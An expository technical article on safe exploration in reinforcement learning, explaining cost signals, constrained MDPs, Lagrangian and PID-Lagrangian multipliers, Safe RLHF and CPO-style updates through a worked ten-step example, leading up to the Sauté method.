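# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: Sauté, CUP and P3O compared

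## What is safe exploration, and what does a cost signal tell the agent?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without its errors doing unacceptable harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of the part it has to pick up. The agent then chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, a run from start to finish, and training changes the policy to raise the average return. Many formulations also multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$,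 where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

The agent learns what an action is worth by taking it, rather than being told which action is right, and then makes the actions that turned out well more probable. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail and could hit someone nearby. A fence would be enough for one arm, but a system that has to work in many different conditions can't always be fenced off.

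Most training takes place in simulation, where an agent's mistakes hurt nobody. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced those environments, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected this to change because some settings, especially those involving people, are hard to simulate well enough. Sauté, CUP and P3O are algorithms for such settings. Sauté adds the remaining safety allowance to what the agent observes, CUP improves the policy and then projects it back inside a limit, and P3O adds a penalty to the training loss. All three require the environment to return a second number alongside the reward.

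### The cost signal and the constrained problem

That second number is the cost signal, which measures harm or risk at each step. In Safety Gym it is 1 by default if the robot did something unsafe, such as driving into a hazard zone or knocking a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. Some environments grade it more finely. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a successor to Safety Gym, includes velocity tasks where the cost depends on how fast the robot moves.

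A cost signal alone gives the agent limited information and can't prevent its first mistakes, because the 1 arrives after the robot has entered the hazard zone. The robot's sensors may well have detected the zone beforehand, but an agent that starts from nothing has no reason to connect those readings with a cost until it has received that cost a few times.

The standard framework for learning with costs is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) With a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$ at step $t$, the problem is

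$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over episodes in which the agent follows $\pi$, and $d$ is the cost limit, which a human designer picks. Sauté calls this limit the safety budget. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to compare the methods.

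A toy problem, the ten-step task, illustrates the definitions. Each episode has ten steps, and at each step the agent chooses between a risky action (reward 1, cost 1) and a safe action (reward 0.4, cost 0). The cost limit is 3 per episode, without discounting. If every step looks the same to the agent, its policy is a single number $p$, the probability of choosing the risky action. The average return is $4 + 6p$ and the average cost is $10p$, so the best policy within the limit has $p = 0.3$, with an average return of 5.8 and an average cost of 3.

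The cost is kept separate from the reward because subtracting a fixed penalty for harm does not reliably produce the behaviour the designer asked for. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the risky action is worth $1 - \lambda$ and the safe one 0.4. If $\lambda$ is below 0.6, the agent does best by taking the risky action every time, and the cost is 10. If $\lambda$ is above 0.6, it does best by never taking it, and the return drops to 4. At exactly 0.6, every value of $p$ scores the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer 0.3.

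The ten-step task is an extreme case because reward and cost both rise linearly with $p$, but the problem is general. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot convert a desired level of safety into the correct penalty before running the algorithm. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing. They add that even a penalty that eventually produces a good agent does not keep costs down during training. OpenAI makes the same case with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. It argues that choosing an acceptable collision rate and letting the algorithm adjust the fine is easier than guessing the fine.

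The main objection to this approach is that someone still has to write the cost function. If that function leaves out some harm, the agent is free to do it, so critics hold that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do, since "do not strike a human" applies to a robot whatever it is assembling. That seems plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it, and it doesn't remove the objection. A guarantee that the agent stays within a limit applies only to the cost the environment returns, which may be a poor measure of harm.

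### Three on average, or never more than three

The policy with $p = 0.3$ satisfies the CMDP's constraint exactly, but its cost exceeds the limit of 3 in about 35% of episodes. The number of risky actions in an episode follows a binomial distribution (ten tosses of a coin that lands on "risky" 30% of the time), so the cost is 4 in 20% of episodes, 5 in another 10%, and 6 or more in nearly 5%.

None of this counts as a failure under the CMDP above, because it only requires the expected cost, meaning the average over episodes, to stay under the limit. The share of episodes that break the limit could be much higher than 35%. An agent with a memory could take the risky action four times in three episodes out of four, and not at all in the fourth. Its average cost would be 3 and its average return 5.8, but it would break the limit in 75% of episodes.

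An almost-sure constraint rules this out. It requires the cost to stay under the limit in every episode, with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d\Big] = 1.$$

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) argues for this version with the example of landing a plane, where succeeding 99% of the time may not be good enough. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of an electric car, where the cost is the energy used and the limit is the battery's capacity. A car that stays within that limit only on average will run out of charge on some trips.

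How much reward the stricter constraint gives up depends on what the agent can observe. If every step of the ten-step task looks the same, only $p = 0$ will do, because any positive $p$ leaves some chance of a fourth risky action. The return falls to 4. But an agent that can keep count may take the risky action three times and the safe one seven times. It earns 5.8, the same as before, and costs exactly 3 in every episode. (In an environment where the same action causes harm only sometimes, the strict limit usually does cost some reward, since the agent has to stop at the limit in unlucky episodes and can't make up for it in lucky ones.)

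*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a very similar example. An agent may go left as often as it likes, collecting one unit of reward and one of damage each time, and then go right. If the damage must stay at or below 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. If only the expected damage must stay at or below $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at each turn, and the damage varies widely between episodes. With $c = 5$, it exceeds 5 in about a third of them.

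Chance constraints lie between the two and allow the cost to exceed the limit with some small probability. In the ten-step task, a tolerance of 5% permits $p = 0.15$ and a return of 4.9. An expected constraint can also enforce this tolerance if it keeps the average cost very small, but this gives up return. The general bound guarantees at most a 5% chance of a cost of 4 or more only when the average cost is at most 0.2, which limits $p$ to 0.02 and the return to 4.12. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly remarks that a suitable cumulative constraint can imply a probabilistic one, though the two are not equivalent.

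| Policy in the ten-step task | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 4.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Risky with probability 0.15 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Risky with probability 0.3 | 5.8 | 3 | 35% |
| Risky three times, then safe | 5.8 | 3 | 0% |
| Always risky | 10.0 | 10 | 100% |

Other constraints apply to each step separately. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as fields where researchers require every action to be safe. A per-step limit below 1 would ban the risky action.

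### A safe policy and a safe education

Everything in the table describes a fixed policy, and leaves out what happened while the agent was learning it. People often confuse the safety of the final policy with safety during training, perhaps because "safe reinforcement learning" covers both. A method can break the limit thousands of times in training and still produce a policy that never breaks it. Sootla and colleagues list violations during training as something Sauté does not currently address, even though it targets an almost-sure constraint. The formulations in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* are much stricter, because they require the constraint to hold during training as well.

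Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's return, its cost, and the cost rate. The cost rate measures safety during training and is the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. If the cost rate times the episode length is at or under the limit, the average cost per training episode was within the limit.

Suppose an agent in the ten-step task spends its first 100 episodes at $p = 0.5$ and the next 900 at $p = 0.2$. The final policy has an average cost of 2 per episode, well within the limit. The cost rate over all of training is 2,300 units over 10,000 steps, or 0.23 per step. That is 2.3 per episode, which is also within the limit. Yet about 83 of the first 100 episodes exceeded the limit, as did about 109 of the remaining 900. These roughly 190 episodes are training violations, meaning episodes that exceed the cost limit while the agent is still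 learning.

Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate because it counts all the harm, including harm below the limit, but they acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish a steady run from one that swings wildly. Violations of the limit matter little in simulation, though they may be the only thing that matters on a factory floor.

### What an action is worth

The algorithms need a way to decide which actions to make more likely, and most of them use the advantage. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the average return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ there and then follows $\pi$. The advantage is the difference,

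$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Putting costs in place of rewards gives the cost advantage $A_C^\pi$, which is positive for actions that are costlier than average.

In the ten-step task with $p = 0.3$, the average reward per step is 0.58 and the average cost is 0.3. The risky action therefore has a reward advantage of $1 - 0.58 = 0.42$ and a cost advantage of 0.7. The safe action has a reward advantage of $-0.18$ and a cost advantage of $-0.3$. An algorithm that uses only the reward advantage will increase $p$.

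By how much does a change of policy pay? An identity that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, credit to Sham Kakade and John Langford gives the exact answer for any old policy $\pi$ and new policy $\pi'$:

$$J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The change in return is the sum of the old policy's advantages for the actions taken while following the new policy. Moving from $p = 0.3$ to $p = 0.5$ gives an average advantage of $0.5 \times 0.42 - 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.12$ per step, or 1.2 over ten steps, which matches the rise in return from 5.8 to 7. The same sum with cost advantages gives 2, which matches the rise in cost from 3 to 5. The identity is useful for safety because, in principle, one can use it to work out the cost of a new policy before adopting it.

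The subscript means that the average runs over states that the *new* policy visits, but so far the agent has only on-policy data, which the current policy collected. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced CUP, gives this as the reason why one can't optimise the identity directly from samples.

The usual way round is a surrogate, an approximation that keeps the old policy's states and corrects only for the actions. It multiplies each recorded advantage by the probability ratio

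$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

so that an action which the new policy would take twice as often counts double. In the ten-step task the surrogate happens to be exact, because nothing the agent does changes the states it will see. A robot has no such luck. A new way of walking takes it to places and postures that the old data hardly cover, and there the estimates of reward and cost may both be badly wrong.

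### Staying close: TRPO and PPO

The surrogate is accurate when the new policy is close to the old one, so one needs a measure of closeness. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one policy's action probabilities are from another's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')[s] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'(a \mid s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. Changing $p$ from 0.3 to 0.33 gives a divergence of 0.002, and changing it from 0.3 to 0.5 gives 0.082.

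Schulman and colleagues proved that the true return of a new policy is at least its surrogate value minus a constant times the largest KL divergence in any state. An update that raises this lower bound can't make the policy worse. But the constant is $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest advantage, or 39,600 times that advantage when $\gamma = 0.99$, so an algorithm that used it would barely change the policy with each update.

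Their practical method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), replaces the constant with a radius $\delta$. It maximises the surrogate over policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. These policies form the trust region, where data collected with the current policy remain informative. Dropping the constant loses the strict guarantee, although the authors report that TRPO still tends to improve steadily in practice.

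With $\delta = 0.01$, one TRPO step in the ten-step task can raise $p$ from 0.3 to about 0.367, which brings the average cost to about 3.67. The trust region keeps the estimates reliable but does not enforce the cost limit.

TRPO is fairly complicated to implement, and it needs second-order information (how the divergence curves as the policy's parameters change). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the explicit region with a change to the objective. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates the advantages $\hat{A}_t$, makes several passes over the batch to improve the policy, and then collects fresh data with the result. During those passes it maximises

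$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch and $\epsilon$ is a small number, typically 0.2. The clip function holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, making it likelier still adds nothing to the objective, and the same goes for a bad action that has become 0.8 times as likely. The minimum ensures that clipping only ever removes a gain. If an update has made a good action rarer, the objective registers the full loss and pulls the policy back.

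In the ten-step task, the risky samples stop raising $p$ when it reaches $0.3 \times 1.2 = 0.36$. The safe samples have negative advantage, and they keep raising $p$ until the safe action's probability has fallen from 0.7 to 0.56, where $p = 0.44$. The KL divergence there is about 0.04, four times the radius in the TRPO example. Clipping only loosely approximates a trust region because it stops each sample's gradient separately and doesn't bound the divergence.

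The clipped objective still works well. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, mostly because training on one task went so badly that the policy ended up far worse than random. With so few runs, the gap between 0.82 and 0.74 is weak evidence that clipping beats a KL penalty, but the gap between either one and using neither is much larger. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes PPO's clipped objective as its starting point.

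The original forms of TRPO and PPO do not use the cost. An agent trained with either one on the ten-step task would raise $p$ from 0.3 towards 1 in small steps, and end with a return of 10 and a cost of 10.

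## How do the standard methods, Lagrange multipliers and CPO, handle costs?

Before Sauté, CUP and P3O, researchers had two standard ways to make PPO and TRPO account for cost. The Lagrangian method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) includes the cost limit as a constraint in each policy update.

### A price that moves

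Since no fixed price reliably produces the right behaviour in the ten-step task, the Lagrangian method lets the price vary. It combines return and cost in a single function, the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, or the price of one unit of cost.

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $L = J_R$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit, which is the solution to the constrained problem.

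In practice the algorithms reverse the order and solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; L(\pi, \lambda),$$

because the inner problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward. Reversing the order can change the answer in some optimisation problems, but it makes no difference in the ten-step task. The Lagrangian there is

$$L = 4 + 6p - \lambda(10p - 3).$$

For $\lambda$ below 0.6 the best choice is $p = 1$, which gives $L = 10 - 7\lambda$. For $\lambda$ above 0.6 it is $p = 0$, which gives $L = 4 + 3\lambda$. So $L$ falls until $\lambda$ reaches 0.6 and rises after that. Its minimum, 5.8, is the best return within the limit. Raising the cost limit by one unit would increase this return by 0.6, the value of $\lambda$ at the minimum.

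The designer doesn't know the right price in advance, so the algorithm searches for it. After each batch of episodes it measures the cost and applies

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price goes up while the cost is over the limit and comes down while the cost is under it.

The policy update then uses the combined advantage $A^\pi - \lambda A_C^\pi$. PPO-Lagrangian uses it in PPO's clipped objective, and TRPO-Lagrangian uses it with TRPO's trust region. In the ten-step task at $p = 0.3$, the risky action has a combined advantage of $0.42 - 0.7\lambda$. This is 0.07 when $\lambda = 0.5$, so the update makes the risky action more likely. When $\lambda = 0.7$, it is −0.07, and the update makes the action less likely.

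In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) introduced RCPO, a version of the method that subtracts $\lambda c$ from the reward at every step and learns one value estimate for the result. They proved that it converges to a policy within the cost limit if two main conditions hold. The multiplier must change much more slowly than the policy, and wherever gradient descent on the cost can get stuck, the cost must already be within the limit. The second condition is plausible for their robots, whose torque they limited to avoid straining the motors, because a robot that applies no torque is within any torque limit. It is less certain for a robot that has to find its way around obstacles.

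The RCPO tests also show the benefit of adjusting the penalty during training. They limited the average torque of a simulated running robot to 25%. With a fixed penalty of 0.00001 the robot used 40.8%, and with a penalty of 0.1 it used 13.9% but earned no reward. With RCPO it used 26.7%, slightly over the limit, and earned a reward of about 1,547. Achiam and colleagues found that a simulated four-legged robot was similarly sensitive to the size of a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 1 it incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

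### Why the price arrives late

However, $\lambda$ may never converge. Suppose that in the ten-step task $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.07, and the agent finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ before each update. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent takes the risky action every time, the cost is 10, and $\lambda$ rises by $0.07 \times 7 = 0.49$. The successive values of $\lambda$ are 0, 0.49, 0.98, 0.77, 0.56, 1.05, 0.84, 0.63, 0.42, 0.91, 0.70, and then 0.49 again, where the cycle restarts. In each cycle of ten rounds, the agent takes only risky actions in three rounds and only safe actions in the other seven.

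The average cost over a cycle is exactly 3, which meets the limit, but no single policy in the cycle has a cost of 3. Whenever training stops, the final policy is at one extreme or the other. A smaller step size would keep the multiplier closer to 0.6, but the policy would still jump between the extremes whenever the multiplier crossed 0.6.

Real algorithms change the policy gradually, and this turns the jumps into waves. If $p$ follows the gradient of $L$ and the multiplier follows its usual rule, then in continuous time

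$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 6 - 10\lambda, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \alpha\,(10p - 3),$$

where $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2} = -100\,\alpha\,(p - 0.3).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. As long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1, it oscillates around 0.3 forever.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives the general form of this argument, which it takes from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. Curvature in the reward and the cost, as functions of the policy's parameters, damps the oscillations. The ten-step task has no curvature, because its reward and cost are both straight lines in $p$. A robotics task usually has some, so its oscillations may die away, though Stooke and colleagues still saw overshoot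 or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

The multiplier causes trouble because it adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even when the cost is already falling fast. Suppose the cost limit is 25, the step size is 0.05, the multiplier starts at 0, and four successive batches have average costs of 45, 35, 25 and 15.

| Batch | Measured cost | $\lambda$ with the usual rule | $\lambda$ with a proportional term |
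|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 35 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.0 | 0 |

Under the usual update rule, the multiplier is still at its peak of 1.5 when the cost falls to the limit. It therefore keeps pushing the cost down well after the agent should have started to earn more reward. By the time the multiplier has fallen far enough, the agent has become too cautious, and the same delay then lets the cost rise past the limit. In a steady oscillation, the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

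A larger step size makes the multiplier respond faster. Stooke and colleagues report that this reduces the oscillations, but that a very large step size lowers the return because the multiplier then swings between extremes from one batch to the next. The convergence proofs also require the multiplier to change slowly, which allows many batches of excess cost before it rises enough to bring the cost down. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods don't guarantee zero violations during learning, and that physical systems often need other safeguards.

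### Damping the multiplier

Engineers who build thermostats and cruise controls know this problem well. A controller that reacts only to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and the usual remedy is to make it react to the current error and to the error's rate of change too. The combination is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier:

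$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\, \partial_k\big).$$

$\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the limit. $I_k$ is the running total of these excesses, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. $\partial_k$ is the increase in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost fell. The three constants weight the terms, and with $K_P = K_D = 0$ the rule is essentially the ordinary multiplier update.

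The last column of the table uses $K_I = 0.05$ and $K_P = 0.1$, and leaves out the derivative term. The price is high at once, when the cost is furthest over the limit, and it drops as the cost drops. By the fourth batch it has reached zero, although the running total alone would still have kept it at 1.0. (With a different price the costs would have been different too, so the column shows only how the rule responds.)

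A proportional term of strength $\beta$ adds $-100\,\beta\,\frac{dp}{dt}$ to the right-hand side of the spring equation. This term acts as friction, so the swings in $p$ die out and it settles at the correct value, 0.3. The integral term is still needed because only it can keep the multiplier at 0.6 once the excess is zero.

The derivative term can raise the multiplier before any violation. If the cost rises from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, with no earlier excess, the ordinary multiplier is 0. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ both at 0.1, the proportional term contributes −0.5 and the derivative term 1.0, so the multiplier is already 0.5. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it never discourages an agent from becoming safer.

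The right value of the multiplier also depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplied every reward in the ten-step task by 10, the best policy would stay the same, but the right value would be 6, and the multiplier would take about ten times as long to reach it with the same step size. Stooke and colleagues handle this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, which makes the right value 1 in the ten-step task whether or not the rewards are multiplied by 10.

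The damping is sound in theory, and Stooke and colleagues found that it worked in practice. Sootla and colleagues, however, saw no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian in their tests, even after considerable tuning. PID-Lagrangian is harder to tune because it has three constants instead of one, and cost estimates from a batch of episodes are noisy, which affects the fast-reacting terms most. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) addresses the lag by keeping the ordinary multiplier and adding a correction that applies only while the cost is over the limit. The correction is gentler where a small change of policy affects the cost a lot, so that the policy doesn't overshoot.

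### A multiplier for language models

The Lagrangian method is also used outside robotics, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. A single preference has to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict.

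*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked responses on each independently, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones below.

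They wanted a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They judged this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. This is the same relaxation as in the CMDP, from an almost-sure constraint to an expected one. To leave a margin, they required an average of −3 or less from the second round of training onwards. They trained the language model with PPO and updated the multiplier alongside it with a rule that changes $\ln \lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive.

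They began with Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, and ran three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These improvements weren't due to the multiplier alone, since each round also included new preference data, and from the second round the researchers attacked the model themselves and added the prompts that had worked.

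Safe RLHF's comparison with fixed penalty weights is a better test of the multiplier itself. It covers seven weights, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, much as in the ten-step task. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF on both measures, as judged by GPT-4.

Later work has mostly tried to fix the weaknesses of Safe RLHF's constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and tries to provide one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation.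 That paper also describes two other successors: SafeDPO, which replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, whereas Safe RLHF constrains only the average.

### CPO: the limit inside the update

A multiplier carried over from one batch to the next is always somewhat out of date. CPO (Achiam et al., 2017) avoids this by computing a new multiplier for every update. It adds to TRPO's optimization problem the constraint that the surrogate cost must stay within the limit.

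For a neural network this problem is too expensive to solve exactly, so CPO approximates it. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the policy's parameters, $g$ the gradient of the return, $b$ the gradient of the cost, and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ the current excess over the limit. The approximate problem is

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta.$$

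The first condition is the linearised cost constraint, which treats the cost as a straight line through its current value. The second is the trust region. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy, so the leading term is quadratic, and the matrix $H$ (the Fisher information matrix) describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. When the problem has a solution and the trust region limits the step, the solution has the form

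$$\Delta^* = \tfrac{1}{\mu}\, H^{-1}\,(g - \nu b),$$

where $\mu$ is a multiplier for the trust region and $\nu$ is one for the cost. So CPO does put a price on cost, but the price is the exact one for the current update.

In the ten-step task, with $p$ as the only parameter, $g = 6$, $b = 10$ and $H = 1/(p(1-p))$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a starting point of $p = 0.2$, the initial cost is 2. The cost constraint would allow $p$ to rise by 0.1, but the trust region allows only 0.057, so the first update goes to $p = 0.257$. Because the cost constraint doesn't limit this update, $\nu$ is 0. In the second update, the trust region would allow a rise of 0.062, but the cost constraint allows only 0.043. CPO stops at exactly $p = 0.3$, and $\nu$ rises to 0.6 in this single update. The ordinary multiplier oscillated around the same value.

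This only works if some policy satisfies both conditions. At $p = 0.5$ the cost is 5, and $p$ would have to fall by 0.2 to meet the limit, but the trust region has a radius of only 0.071. CPO then makes a recovery step. It ignores the reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the cost fastest:

$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

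Two recovery steps take $p$ to 0.429 and then to 0.359. The limit is now close enough to meet in one update, and the third update returns to $p = 0.3$. The policies at 0.5, 0.429 and 0.359 all have an average cost above the limit, and the agent must run each of them to collect data for the next update.

The ten-step task makes CPO look better than it usually would, because the task's cost is exactly linear in $p$. In a robotics task, CPO's straight line is only a tangent to the cost curve, so the proposed step may break the limit even on CPO's own estimates. CPO therefore checks each proposed step against the data and shrinks it until the estimates meet the constraints (a backtracking line search). Achiam and colleagues also gave CPO a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

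They describe their guarantee as one of near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration. If CPO could solve its problem without the linear and quadratic approximations, the new policy's cost would be at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state, ignoring sign. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never be more than 100 anyway, so the bound says nothing unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07. It explains why small steps are safer, but it's a poor basis for promising anyone that a particular robot will stay within its limit.

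CPO did better in training than the bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues compared it with a Lagrangian method that had the same trust region, and CPO generally stayed closer to the limit. When they started the multiplier at 1,000 to make the Lagrangian method safe from the outset, it stayed within the limit but sometimes earned much less reward. Ray and colleagues later found in Safety Gym that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, so CPO's more careful update does not always give better results.

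CPO also requires a lot of computation, because $H$ has one row and one column for every parameter of the policy. The network that Achiam and colleagues used for a simulated humanoid is tiny by current standards, with about 9,000 parameters, but its $H$ has about 81 million entries. Like TRPO, CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ through repeated multiplications by $H$ instead of computing $H^{-1}$. This takes less computation but adds another approximation, and it leaves CPO much harder to implement than PPO with a multiplier.

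### Projection and first-order updates

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) objected that CPO's problem can have no solution when the current policy is over the cost limit. Its method, PCPO, splits CPO's update in two and always has a next step. It first makes an ordinary TRPO update that ignores the cost, then projects the result, replacing it with the closest policy that meets the linearised cost constraint. "Closest" can refer either to the KL divergence or to the plain distance between parameters.

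In the ten-step task, PCPO's reward step moves $p$ from 0.5 to 0.571, and its projection then moves it to 0.3. CPO needed three updates to get from 0.5 to 0.3. PCPO's trust region applies only to the reward step, and the complete move from 0.5 to 0.3 has a KL divergence of about 0.08, eight times the radius. This does no harm in the ten-step task, but if a robot's policy changes this much in one update, data collected under the old policy may be a poor guide to the new one. PCPO's worst-case bound reflects this risk, since it gets looser as the current policy's excess cost grows. PCPO also needs $H^{-1}$ for the reward step, whichever distance it uses for the projection.

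First order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS) does away with $H^{-1}$. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, first look for the best updated policy among all possible action probabilities, whether or not the network can represent them. With a KL trust region, that policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\mu}\right).$$

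Actions with a positive combined advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely. In the ten-step task at $p = 0.3$ with $\nu = 0.6$, both exponents are zero, so the policy does not change. FOCOPS then trains the network to match this ideal policy as closely as possible. The method is called "first-order" because this step needs only ordinary gradients.

### What was left to fix

All of these methods constrain the average cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. In the ten-step task they all aim for $p = 0.3$, which exceeds the limit in 35% of episodes, and a better multiplier or a more exact update wouldn't change that. In a driving task that Sootla and colleagues tested, CPO's average cost per episode was 16.75, but the costliest tenth of episodes had costs of 53 or more. Sauté was meant to remove this weakness. It includes the remaining budget in the agent's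 state, so that the agent can stop taking risks when the budget runs out.

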